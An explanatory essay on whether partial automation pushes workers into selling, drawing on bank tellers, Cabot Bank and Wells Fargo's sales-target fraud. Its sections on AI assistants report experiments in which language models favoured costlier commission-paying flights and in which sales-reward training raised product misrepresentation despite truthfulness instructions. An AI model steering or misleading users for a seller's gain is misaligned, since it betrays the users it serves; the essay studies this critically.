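# When automating part of a job shifts people into persuasion and sales, and whether AI assistants take on the same incentives

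## How automating part of a job can leave selling as the rest

Partial automation means that software or a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job and a person keeps the others, which are called the remaining work. Cash machines, telephone menus and chatbots have all partly automated customer-facing jobs. In these jobs, the remaining work often includes persuasion tasks, which aim to change what another person believes, chooses or buys. Examples include cross-selling (offering an existing customer another product) and upselling (offering a more expensive version of the product the customer wants).

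One claim is that partial automation pushes workers' remaining tasks toward influence and upselling. A second is that AI assistants that take over customer-facing work acquire the same sales incentives, meaning any reward, target, instruction or training signal that makes a purchase count as success for the seller. Assistants here are products built on a large language model (a system trained to produce text) that answer and act for a user. Labour economists have long studied how automation changes the content of jobs, and computer scientists have recently begun testing assistants that have products to promote, but no established literature connects the two lines of research.

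### A job as a bundle of tasks

The claim about workers assumes that a job can lose some of its parts and keep the rest. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) gave economists a widely used way to describe this in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They treated work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to code them. They classed repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's work, as routine and expected computers to largely take over such tasks. They classed persuading and selling as nonroutine, along with medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others, and expected computers to make people more productive at these tasks.

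Their model expresses this as Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computer capital is added to routine labour, so a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so an hour of it becomes more valuable as the supply of routine work grows. When computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, pay for routine work falls, and workers who could do either kind of task move toward nonroutine tasks.

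American data from 1960 to 1998 fit the prediction. On a scale set at 50 for 1960, Autor and colleagues found that nonroutine interactive work had risen to 62.2 by 1998, while routine cognitive work had fallen to 44.4. This is good evidence that work shifted toward dealing with people, but weak evidence that it shifted toward selling, because interactive work also includes managing people.

Employers decide which tasks to group into one job, and they can regroup them after automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the trade-off. Splitting two tasks between workers takes extra time for hand-offs, while giving both to one worker avoids the hand-offs but means paying throughout for someone with both skills. AI reduces the skill and time that some tasks require, so jobs may become broader or narrower. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*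 (2026) adds that when tasks are only weakly connected, AI can remove one from the job and leave a narrower human role, whereas tasks that depend closely on each other tend to stay together.

### The clerk's forty hours

Suppose a clerk works 40 hours a week, spending 30 on transactions, 5 on selling and 5 on other work. Software then removes 20 of the transaction hours. The share of time spent selling now depends on what the employer does next. The table shows this for an employer that starts with 100 such clerks.

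| What the employer does | Transactions | Selling | Other work | Selling as share of the job | Weekly selling hours, all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 30 | 5 | 5 | 12.5% | 500 |
| Halves the staff | 20 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 500 |
| Keeps the staff, spreads the freed hours in proportion | 20 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 1,000 |
| Keeps the staff, moves the freed hours to selling | 10 | 25 | 5 | 62.5% | 2,500 |
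| Keeps the staff, moves the freed hours to other work | 10 | 5 | 25 | 12.5% | 500 |

When the employer halves the staff, selling doubles as a share of each remaining job because 50 clerks now do as much selling in total as 100 did before. The new share is the old share divided by the fraction of work that the software did not take, or 12.5% ÷ 0.5 = 25%. The share of other work doubles too, so the increase does not by itself show that automation pushes clerks toward selling in particular. Selling's share grows further as software takes over more work. If software removed all 30 transaction hours and the employer cut the staff to a quarter, selling would fill half of each remaining job, though the firm's total selling hours would stay the same.

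If the firm instead keeps its staff and gives all the freed time to selling, the clerk sells for 25 hours out of 40, and the firm does five times as much selling as before. This is a push toward sales in particular, because the employer could have put those hours into other work. If the firm gives selling just part of the freed time, selling gains more than its proportional share only when it gets more than a quarter of that time, which here means more than 5 of the 20 hours.

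So if a survey finds that sales now take up a larger share of the average clerk's week, either explanation could be right. Telling them apart requires the number of staff and the total hours spent selling, and published accounts of changing jobs often give neither.

Gans discusses the same ambiguity in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, using a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time on strategy and understanding the client. Gans points out that there could equally be less legal work to do and fewer lawyers doing it.

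### Why an employer might choose selling

Managers have generally believed that people are better than machines at winning a customer's trust. In 2003 this belief had a technical basis, as Autor and colleagues wrote that very few computer technologies could form persuasive arguments. Language models have since removed that limit, but managers who still hold the belief will act on it. Salesforce, a business-software company, is a recent example. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told investors that the company was expanding mainly in sales and adding no engineers or administrative staff (Burleigh, 2026, *As AI slashes white-collar jobs*). He said AI agents could qualify potential customers and provide service, but on selling, "agents are not exactly doing that".

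A more mundane reason is that the employer already pays for the contact. The customer is at the counter or on the phone, the clerk has the account open, and mentioning a savings product takes half a minute. A separate salesperson would have to reach the customer again and get their attention a second time, and firms combine tasks to avoid that kind of hand-off. However, this reason holds only while some transactions still bring customers to a person. In the example, the clerk keeps 10 hours of these transactions, which have to provide the opportunities for 25 hours of selling.

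When production gets cheaper, finding buyers can also become the bottleneck. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model production as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others. A worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends that time on the remaining tasks and does them better, which they call the focus mechanism. The model implies a shift to sales only where sales is among the tasks the worker keeps, and the case for spending most of the worker's time on sales is strongest where difficulty finding buyers holds the firm back. Benioff's account of Salesforce fits that condition. By his account, AI tools had made the engineers more productive, their number had stayed at around 15,000 for about two years, and the company still had "so many different parts of the market" to reach.

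Salesforce is a single firm, though, and it sells AI agents, so its chief executive has reasons to advertise how much engineering they can do. Part of the sales hiring was simply a response to demand for its AI products, for which the company planned in 2024 to recruit 2,000 salespeople. The growth also came from new hires, so it provides little evidence about what happens to people whose own tasks are automated.

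Selling is also partly a contest between rivals, and the demand for effort in a contest has no natural limit. Among earlier works, *Capitalism in the age of robots* (Turner, 2018), a lecture by the then chair of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, comes closest to stating the claim about workers. Turner imagines 100 farmers who become twice as productive, so that 50 can grow the same food. The other 50 could make something new, or they could become 25 criminals and 25 police officers, which would keep them busy but leave nobody better off. Turner puts much of marketing and advertising in this "zero-sum" category, along with divorce law and tax planning, because each side's effort largely cancels the other's. If two competing banks both double their selling hours, their market shares may not change, yet neither can safely cut back alone. Once people have enough of a product, more automation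 of its manufacture reduces jobs, but automating part of a contest may only make each side compete harder.

Turner concedes that many activities are part contest and part useful, and selling is surely one of them, since a clerk who tells a customer about a cheaper loan has done that customer a service. The larger difficulty is that Turner describes where labour goes across a whole economy over decades, and people do not move between occupations that easily. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, maps occupations by cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills and estimates that American workers hit by automation or AI recover only about 20% of their wage losses by changing occupation, because the jobs closest to theirs in skill tend to be hit as well. An employer who changes the mix of tasks within an existing job avoids most of that friction. A shift toward selling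 is therefore more plausible within a job than between jobs, although someone who was good at the cashier's work may not be good at selling.

### Where else the hours can go

The simplest alternative is that the firm cuts jobs. Turner himself notes that a robot that cannot do everything any one employee does may still allow a firm to break up 100 jobs, automate parts of each and employ far fewer people. Hiring data from the British civil service are consistent with this. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, analysed 283,484 vacancies and scored how much of each role current AI could perform. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, roles that scored one standard deviation higher had about 10.4% fewer postings, though the comparison does not establish that AI caused the fall.

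Checking the machine's work can also take up the freed time. Ledingham and colleagues also asked a language model to redesign 10,000 civil service roles. In its proposals, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, and assurance, which is largely the review of AI output, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. The civil service did not carry out these suggestions. Government departments also have little to sell, so the exercise cannot predict what a bank would do. It does show how readily supervision and routine reporting fill freed hours when nobody has set a different goal. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives a reason to think that checking will not take up all the freed time, since checking many steps takes less time than doing them.

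Some firms will use the freed capacity to provide more of the same service. If automation lowers the price, more people may buy, and staff may stay busy with much the same work, as in the usual example of bank tellers after the cash machine. Other firms will lose all contact with the customer. Autor and colleagues noted that cash machines had taken over many of the teller's functions without being able to "make polite conversation while tallying change". For a bank that hopes to cross-sell, that conversation was the valuable part, because tellers can't make offers to customers who never come to the counter.

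*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) warns that firms often do not know in advance whether they can safely automate much of a job, and that some will have to reverse course at a cost. Data collected in the first year after adoption can therefore reflect an arrangement that will not last.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Work that shifts toward persuasion does not necessarily become dishonest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence, and it succeeds only if they survive the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that person's capacity to reason. A clerk can persuade a customer to open a savings account by showing that it would pay more interest than the current account. Inventing a deadline to hurry the decision would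 be manipulation, even if the account suits the customer.

The boundary is less settled than these two cases suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that writers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, which leaves open whether every influence that is neither of those counts as manipulation. Much ordinary selling is neither, such as flattering the customer or describing the favoured product warmly and its rival flatly.

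An adviser has a conflict of interest whenever the best advice for the customer is not the advice that earns money for the adviser or their employer. A clerk on commission has one even on a day when every recommendation is sound. Because the conflict gives a motive to mislead but does not prove that anyone has done so, evidence of harm to customers has to come from different observations than evidence of a sales incentive.

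### How an assistant could come to sell

An AI assistant has no wage or manager to give it a reason to sell, so any sales incentive must arise in another way. There are three ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in the clerk's branch.

The operator, meaning the company that deploys the assistant, can ask it to sell. It can name products to favour, as a branch manager might, in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set language models to work as flight-booking agents for a company that earned commission on certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines without requiring it. The sponsored flights cost substantially more than the alternatives, so each recommendation either saved the traveller money or earned the company a commission. Because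 the models were free to decline, their choices also show how they behave by default when the two interests conflict.

In some professions, human advisers have a legal duty to put the client first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) observes that a conversational assistant has no such duty to its user and could favour an advertiser without the user knowing.

The operator can also leave the answer alone and put the selling around it, as a branch does with leaflets at the counter. It can choose whether an advertisement appears beneath the reply, which shops have a purchase button and what the assistant offers to do next. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes the conflicting interests involved. Publishers want assistants to show the advertisements on the pages they read. Assistant makers have their own ways of earning money and little reason to carry advertising that pays someone else.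 Users would mostly prefer an answer without advertisements. As one remedy, the paper considers having publishers share advertising revenue with the assistant's operator. That would settle the publishers' complaint by giving the operator a financial interest in showing the advertisements, without any change to the model.

Finally, the incentive can come from training. Developers adjust a model by rewarding some outputs over others, so if they reward the outputs that sell, the model will produce more of them. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real electronics products. Another language model played twenty customers choosing between the pitches, and El and Zou trained the model that wrote them on whichever pitch the majority preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to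 predict the customers' comments.

With that variant, the trained Llama model beat the untrained version in about 56% of contests, against the 50% expected by chance, and human participants preferred its pitches at about the same rate (520 of 925 comparisons). Pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%. For Qwen, the sales advantage was close to zero, but misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.27%. The absolute rates are low, and the Qwen result does not fit a simple trade of honesty for sales, but in both models the reward for selling increased misrepresentation despite instructions to stay truthful.

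An incentive to sell is easier to remove when it comes from a system prompt, where an operator can delete a line in a minute, than when the model acquired it in training. A tendency acquired in training is present in every product that uses the model, including products whose operators have nothing to sell.

### What would count as evidence

The best support for the claim about workers would be a record of how the same employees spent their time before and after automation, together with staff numbers and a comparison group that did not get the software. Gans similarly calls for data on task-level time use before and after adoption. The claim would be stronger if total selling hours rose and selling took up a larger share of the freed time than it previously had of the job. It would be weaker if staff numbers fell while selling hours stayed flat, or if the freed time went to checking, more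 of the same service, or anything that doesn't involve customers. Researchers would also need to rule out other causes. For example, if a bank introduces bonuses for countable sales in the same year as new software, selling will increase, but the software may have had little to do with it.

Comparing AI users with non-users is an unreliable way to measure how AI changes jobs. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Users of generative AI were 13 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. AI had spread further through exposed occupations in some countries than in others. Henseke used this variation to compare groups of occupations across countries, and found no detectable effect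 of AI on either measure. One likely explanation is that people whose jobs were already changing were more likely to take up AI. The survey was done early in AI's adoption, so it can't rule out later effects.

The claim about assistants is easier to test by experiment, because a researcher can run the same model with and without a sponsor and count the recommendations. A shift toward the sponsored product supports the claim, and supports it more strongly if that product is worse for the user. The experiment shows only what an assistant does once someone has supplied the incentive. Finding out whether companies do supply it requires evidence about their contracts, product design and training practices. Showing that the incentives are the "same" also requires evidence that assistants face pressures like those on the staff they replace, and did not merely pick up advertising habits from the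 internet.

If light resistance removed the effect, that would count against the claim, or at least narrow it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran four sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the sponsor's advantage in every model. But shoppers have to know to ask, and the paper identifies harmful sponsored products as the case where teaching them to ask does not solve the problem.

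## Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are the standard example of people who kept their jobs after a machine took over much of their work. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. The machines dispensed money and accepted deposits, two of a teller's most common tasks, yet for decades the number of tellers did not fall. Economists usually use this example to show that automation need not destroy jobs. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) adds that tellers moved toward selling as the machines took over cash handling. Good counts support the claim about jobs, but the evidence on selling is patchier and suggests a smaller change than Bessen describes.

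### How new branches kept tellers in work

Cash machines spread slowly at first. The United States had 13,800 in 1979, according to *Retail Banking*, a late-1990s study by Frei, Harker and Hunter of how banks innovate. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a Conversable Economist blog post based on Bessen's data, gives about 100,000 for 1990 and about 400,000 for later years. Teller jobs rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine*, by the University of Michigan's Ford School. But the American workforce also grew a great deal over those forty years. Much of the increase in teller jobs must also have come before the machines were common, since Conversable Economist describes teller numbers as steady or slightly higher while the machines were arriving.

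In Bessen's explanation, cash machines did some of the tellers' work, so each branch needed fewer tellers and cost less to run. Banks wanted a larger share of the market, so they opened branches at sites that would once have lost money, and each new branch needed some tellers. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers at a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

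The growth in branches does not fully offset the fall in tellers per branch. A city with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers in 1988 would have needed only 1,300 tellers at 13 per branch. Adding 43 branches would have raised the total to 1,859, still 7% below the 1988 level. On these figures, new branches replaced about four-fifths of the lost urban jobs. Any national increase must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller towns, unless the two figures cover slightly different years or branches.

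Economists call demand elastic when it responds strongly to a fall in price or cost. Bessen compares bank branches to nineteenth-century weaving, where machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth and the number of weavers still rose, because people bought so much more cloth when it was cheap. An article from the World Economic Forum (2016) applies the same reasoning to tellers and reports that their number also rose after the late 1990s when counted as full-time equivalents, so banks had not simply divided the same work among more part-time staff.

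Looser limits on interstate banking also gave banks a reason to open more branches. For much of the twentieth century, American law restricted banking across state lines. Frei and colleagues report that in 1979 banks could legally reach 6.5% of the country's banking assets from a typical state, and by 1994 they could reach 69.4%. Banks entering new territory needed branches whether or not cash machines had made them cheaper. Bessen's figures are consistent with the cost explanation, but we cannot tell from them how much of the 43% it accounts for.

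### Who did the selling

Bessen writes that as banks fought for market share, tellers became part of the "relationship banking team". Such a bank tries to earn money from all of a customer's business over many years and depends less on fees from single transactions. A teller who knew a small-business owner could help sell that owner high-margin products, so dealing with people came to matter more than handling cash. This is plausible, but Bessen gives no data on how tellers spent their time or how many sold anything.

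Frei and colleagues studied "National Bank", their pseudonym for one of the larger American commercial banks, as it tried to turn hundreds of branches into shops for financial products. The bank moved administration and routine account servicing to central offices. Customers who dialled their branch's usual number reached a call centre. Those who walked in found a cash machine, a telephone and an employee ready to explain both. They saw a teller only if they insisted or needed one, for example to deposit cash. The bank's consultants predicted, too optimistically, that the branches would need 65% fewer tellers.

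National had automated part of the work and set aside the freed time for selling, but it gave the selling to a new post, the financial specialist, rather than to tellers. It created the post by merging several service and sales positions and filled it mostly with staff who already worked at the branch's desks. The tellers' work changed little, but they lost a route to promotion because the bank now wanted specialists with different skills and usually wanted new applicants to have a college degree.

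The specialists had more time to sell but found it hard to use. They were used to selling when an opening came up during routine service, and the redesign had moved much of that service elsewhere. Some said their sales had fallen as a result. Frei and colleagues also suspected that the new arrangements were replacing some of the conversations they were meant to improve. The clerk with 25 hours of selling and only 10 of transactions would face the same problem.

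Wharton Magazine's *Retail Banking's Hard Sell* reported similar findings in 1999. Larry Hunter, one of the three researchers, had analysed two years of data from 200 branches of one bank. Salespeople there sold loans and investments and earned incentive pay. In Hunter's words, they "need to like selling and they need to like money". Tellers needed to feel loyal to their branch and the people in it, and incentive pay mattered less for them. The bank was rebuilding its whole branch system at the time and may well have been National, so the two accounts are best treated as one piece of evidence.

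Other banks did involve tellers in selling, though usually indirectly. Citibank and the much smaller South Umpqua Bank trained tellers to notice what a customer might need and refer the customer to a colleague who could close the sale, according to American Banker's *Today's Teller Embodies Banking's Evolution*. Many banks tied tellers' bonuses to referrals that ended in a purchase. New computers helped because tellers could now see all of a customer's dealings with the bank at the press of a button, a manager at Albank explains in American Banker's *PC Networks Nudging Tellers into Sales Role*. A representative of IBM, which was working on the system, thought tellers could help sales most by alerting the sales staff to potential customers.

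Even brief referrals could take up a large part of a teller's day. American Banker's *Turning Tellers into Sellers*, an opinion piece, estimated that a teller saw about 100 people a day, for two or three minutes each, and could easily spend another minute selling to each of them. That would take an hour and forty minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. The piece was recommending this and does not show that tellers were already doing it. Another American Banker piece, *Training and Incentives Can Turn Tellers into Seller*, called teller referrals the best predictor of how much a branch's bankers sold, but found that tellers' training had not changed to match. The piece was urging banks to do more, which was a reason to stress how little they were doing. Even so, the two pieces suggest that turning tellers into sellers was an ambition many banks had yet to act on. MIT Sloan Management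 Review's *Adding Value in Banking* similarly describes four companies that had redesigned jobs around customer relationships and calls them the exception among service firms.

A Canadian bank worker told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, about starting as a teller, gradually becoming a salesperson and then receiving sales goals. The worker later moved to a back office with no direct customer contact but still had goals for referring customers to the sales staff, and said that meeting them within an eight-hour day was "impossible". This is one person's experience, but it does not fit the idea that selling fills time freed by machines, because the worker had no spare time and the pressure came from sales targets. Such targets later became notorious through the Wells Fargo scandal.

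Banks differed a good deal. For *It's Not Just the ATMs*, Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues (2001) interviewed staff at two American banks between 1997 and 1999. Restructuring and new technology had raised the earnings of college-educated workers, but the two banks followed different strategies for lower-skilled jobs, and tellers in particular fared differently as a result. Hunter and colleagues conclude that new technology gives managers an opportunity to reorganise work, while the managers' strategy determines what happens to jobs and pay. Two banks are too few to show which strategy was more common, but the study casts doubt on the idea that cash machines alone determined what tellers would do next.

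### Two floors of one bank

Managers had just as much influence in the back office, where nobody sold anything. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied two departments of "Cabot Bank", one of the 20 largest banks in the United States. In 1994 the bank introduced cameras that photographed each cheque as it went through the sorting machine, and software that read the amount. Any authorised employee could then call up a cheque's image on a screen, whereas the paper cheque could be on only one desk at a time.

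The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. A proof machine operator had done the whole job, from removing staples and typing in amounts to checking that each deposit added up. Managers split up this job using a template from the equipment vendor. Software read the clearly written amounts. One group prepared the paper, another typed in the amounts that the software could not read, and a third tracked down deposits that did not balance. In 1998 dollars, the old job had paid $10.03 an hour. Preparing cheques now paid $9.51, balancing deposits paid $11.00, and the fastest typists could earn $13.50 with bonuses.

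Upstairs, clerks dealt with problems such as overdrafts and requests to stop a payment. At first, each clerk handled only one kind of problem. A customer who wrote several cheques without enough money in the account and then tried to stop them could create work for three clerks, none of whom saw the whole case. The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the system. The bank then had each clerk handle every kind of problem for a set of accounts. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour.

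The same technology came with narrower jobs downstairs and broader jobs upstairs. Managers had less choice downstairs, because moving images between desks at almost no cost made it cheaper to divide the work, and federal rules about returning paper cheques limited what the department could change. According to a Cabot manager, some other banks with the same technology had kept narrow jobs for the work Cabot did upstairs.

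The upstairs department also shows how easily people can credit a machine with a change that managers made. It started with 650 clerks. The bank reorganised their jobs before the imaging equipment arrived, and 530 clerks could then do the same work. A year after the equipment arrived, there were 470. Reorganisation therefore accounted for 120 of the 180 jobs that went. Anyone who compared only the first and last figures would have attributed all 180 to the equipment. But as Autor and colleagues point out, managers may have thought the reorganisation worthwhile only because they knew the equipment was coming. The same difficulty affects the history of tellers, because banks were changing pay and sales strategy while they were adding cash machines.

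Growth protected jobs at Cabot, much as new branches had protected tellers. The number of deposit workers needed for a million cheques fell from 67 to 53, according to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a plainer account of the same study. Over the same decade, the nightly volume rose from 1 million cheques to 2.8 million, and the downstairs department laid nobody off. However, most of that growth came from buying smaller banks, so some of the work had moved to Cabot from elsewhere. Upstairs, the bank cut jobs by not replacing people who left, and high-school graduates had held almost all the lost jobs.

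Cabot is a counterexample to the claim that automation pushes people toward persuasion. Software took over part of two jobs there, and the people who stayed spent their time removing staples, typing and sorting out errors. Better-paid work that required more judgement followed on one floor, but it was not sales work. This suggests that people shift toward selling only if they have contact with customers.

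### Why banks wanted to sell

Even where staff did meet customers, banks had reasons to push sales that had little to do with the time cash machines freed. Savers were moving money from deposits into investment funds. In the mid-1990s, Fidelity and Merrill Lynch each offered more than 100 mutual funds, while the typical bank offered 17. Lawmakers were also relaxing limits on the products banking groups could handle, and banks responded by buying fund managers, brokers and insurers, whose products they could sell to their depositors. Competition and deregulation would have pushed banks toward sales even without cash machines.

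The machines did contribute, but partly because they saved less money than banks had hoped. Frei and colleagues cite consultants' estimates that a transaction cost about $1.40 with a teller and $0.40 at a cash machine. Customers then began withdrawing smaller amounts more often. Someone who had once withdrawn $100 from a teller might now take out $20 from a machine on five separate days, which cost the bank $2.00 instead of $1.40. For some groups of customers, the total cost of service hardly changed.

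Banks had added machines and call centres and had already cut what they could from the back office, so they looked for more revenue, usually by selling more products to each existing customer. They believed a customer with several products would be cheaper to serve per product and less likely to leave. In this account, banks turned to selling because automation saved less than they had hoped, whereas in Bessen's account they did so because it made branches cheaper to run and tellers more valuable. Both could have happened at once, since a branch can become cheaper to staff while the whole network of branches, machines and call centres becomes more expensive.

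To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare banks that faced the same competition but installed cash machines at different times. If tellers at the early adopters started selling sooner, the machines probably mattered. If all the banks turned to selling when investment funds began taking their deposits, competition would be the better explanation. Neither Bessen nor Frei and colleagues make that comparison. The timing suggests that competition and deregulation were large causes, because banks began rebuilding branches around sales in the same years that the market was opening up and they were losing deposits to investment funds.

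### When customers stopped coming

Every version of the teller's sales role depended on customers coming into the branch, and in the mid-1990s they still came. Frei and colleagues cite a survey in which 86.7% of American households used a branch in person and 3.7% banked by computer. Hunter told Wharton Magazine that customers kept adding new ways to deal with their bank without giving up the old ones, which greatly annoyed the banks. A bank could therefore move transactions to machines and still expect customers to visit.

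The smartphone ended that, because people who could deposit a cheque by photographing it and pay a friend through an app had fewer reasons to visit a branch. In March 2026 the essayist David Oks revisited the teller story, calling it a minor parable of the economics profession. According to a summary in Fortune (2026), he argues that the parable leaves out half the tale, because teller employment has since "fallen off a cliff". Oks describes the later change as the replacement of a whole paradigm, in contrast to the automation of tasks, as when the cash machine took over part of the work inside a branch.

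The difference matters for Bessen's mechanism, in which cheaper branches led to more branches because customers were there to use them. When visits fall, each visit has to cover a larger share of the rent and wages, and closing the branch starts to look better than opening another. Tellers also have fewer chances to sell. A teller who spends a minute selling to each of 100 daily customers sells for 100 minutes a day. With 40 customers, that falls to 40 minutes, however much free time the teller has.

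Most of the fall in teller jobs must have come after 2010, when the Ford School's count was still about 600,000. Fortune dates the fall from the early 2000s, which is too early and predates the iPhone, first sold in 2007. Mobile banking is likely the main cause but probably not the only one, because the financial crisis had also given banks reasons to cut costs and close branches.

Bank branches kept selling products as teller numbers fell. *Teller Compensation Evolving Pay Strategies*, by the pay consultancy McLagan, reports that by 2019 more than 40% of surveyed firms used a title other than "teller". Job descriptions commonly included explaining the bank's products and self-service apps. Since about 2013, some banks had also been hiring "universal bankers", who combine sales and service. Banks expected them to eventually replace tellers entirely. This had not happened, but at banks that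 relied heavily on universal bankers, tellers' share of branch staff typically fell by more than half.

Universal bankers, whose role nominally combines sales and service, do not always do both at once. Curinos' *Universal Bankers*, based on another consultancy's survey, found that more than half of the institutions assigned them to one or the other, depending on the shift or time of day. It also found that universal bankers left in their first year nearly as often as tellers did. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, describes entry-level posts giving way to hybrid ones that require digital, problem-solving and interpersonal skills, and warns that workers without degrees are the most exposed. Interpersonal skills help with selling, but also with calming an angry customer or showing someone how to use an app, so demand for them is weak evidence of a move into sales.

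For most tellers, selling was a temporary and often small part of the job. It worked because customers came in for other business, and it shrank once they could do that business on a phone. The falling number of tellers does not prove that they were poor at selling, because they also had fewer customers to sell to. Selling has lasted longer in specialist and universal-banker jobs, but at National Bank those jobs went mostly to people who had not been tellers.

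## Sales targets in bank branches

Banks that wanted branch staff to sell usually gave them targets. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, targets led thousands of employees to open accounts that customers had not asked for, forge signatures and move customers' money without permission. The bank's directors, its regulators and federal prosecutors all investigated, so the effects of the targets on employees are unusually well documented.

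### Eight products per household

In 1998 Wells Fargo merged with Norwest, a bank whose chief executive had promoted cross-selling since the late 1980s. *The "King of Cross-Sell" and the Race to Eight* (Tanglis, 2016) follows the policy through the merged bank's annual reports. In 1999 the average household had 3.4 Wells Fargo products, and the bank wanted to raise that to eight. John Stumpf, its chief executive, later told shareholders that the bank had picked eight because it rhymed with "great". The average had reached 6.27 by mid-2016. A consultancy found that American bank customers typically had 2.71 products with their main bank, though that figure is per customer rather than per household.

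Wells Fargo's independent directors commissioned the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which describes how the pressure to grow reached individual employees. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, and her head of planning set sales goals that rose almost every year. The bank divided the goals among regions and then among branches. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts, and employees could check their own scorecards at any time. In Los Angeles, according to a complaint by the city attorney, district managers went over each employee's sales at 11 a.m., 1 p.m., 3 p.m. and 5 p.m.

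The bonuses were small. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Over 60 working days, nine sales a day is 540 sales, so the lower bonus was worth less than 50 cents a sale. But promotion also depended largely on sales, and witnesses told the inquiry that the bank sometimes moved or dismissed people who missed their goals.

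### Accounts without consent

Wells Fargo settled a criminal investigation in February 2020 through the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. In it, the bank admitted that some employees had talked customers into second accounts they did not need. Others had used customers' details to open accounts or order cards without asking, and changed the phone numbers on file so that the customers would not find out. Some employees also used relatives to meet their sales targets. The directors' inquiry found a branch manager whose teenage daughter had 24 accounts and whose husband had 21.

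Wells Fargo's own analysis identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers might not have authorised. About 85,000 of them led to fees totalling roughly $2 million, or about $24 each, according to a consent order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2016), a federal regulator. Staff also submitted about 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. Some of these accounts and applications may have been genuine, and the counts cover only part of the period of misconduct. In the 2020 settlement, Wells Fargo admitted opening millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016, but gave no exact number.

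Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300 for sales misconduct that affected customers. Almost all who were dismissed or resigned worked in branches. When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the bank was firing about 1% of its branch division each year for sales violations, he took this as evidence that nearly everyone else was honest. The directors pointed out that the figure included only people who had been caught, and that new people were being caught every year.

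In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties: $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $35 million to the national bank regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. The 2020 settlement cost it $3 billion, including $500 million for investors, whom the bank had misled about the success of its cross-selling, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (2020).

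### Pressure and pay

The directors concluded that the main cause was the bank's sales culture and its way of managing performance, made worse by aggressive managers. The bank also gave its divisions much independence, which helped Tolstedt resist outside scrutiny. Lawyers for the inquiry read 1,341 records of investigations into employees who had been dismissed or had resigned. These employees often blamed pressure to sell and rarely mentioned bonuses. People caught cheating have a reason to blame their boss rather than their own greed, but the bonuses were about a dollar a sale or less, which makes the employees' account easier to believe. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had blamed both targets and bonuses.

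*One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called such reports only nominally independent. The four directors who led the inquiry had an interest in blaming the branch division, because they were up for re-election within weeks and a firm that advises shareholders had recommended voting against all of them. The facts Wells Fargo later admitted to prosecutors point to the same main cause as the report, high sales goals and the pressure to meet them, though the prosecutors relied partly on evidence the board had gathered.

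Better evidence comes from the funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. A low rate suggests that staff are opening accounts people do not want, and the rate fell when targets rose, both over the years and within each year. It dropped from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet, then rose above 95% by 2016. Each January the bank ran a campaign with higher daily targets, and in every year from 2008 the January rate was below that year's average. Customers might behave differently in January for other reasons, however, and the recovery after 2013 may be due to slower growth in the goals, closer monitoring of staff, or both, since the bank made these changes at about the same time.

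### When only one task can be counted

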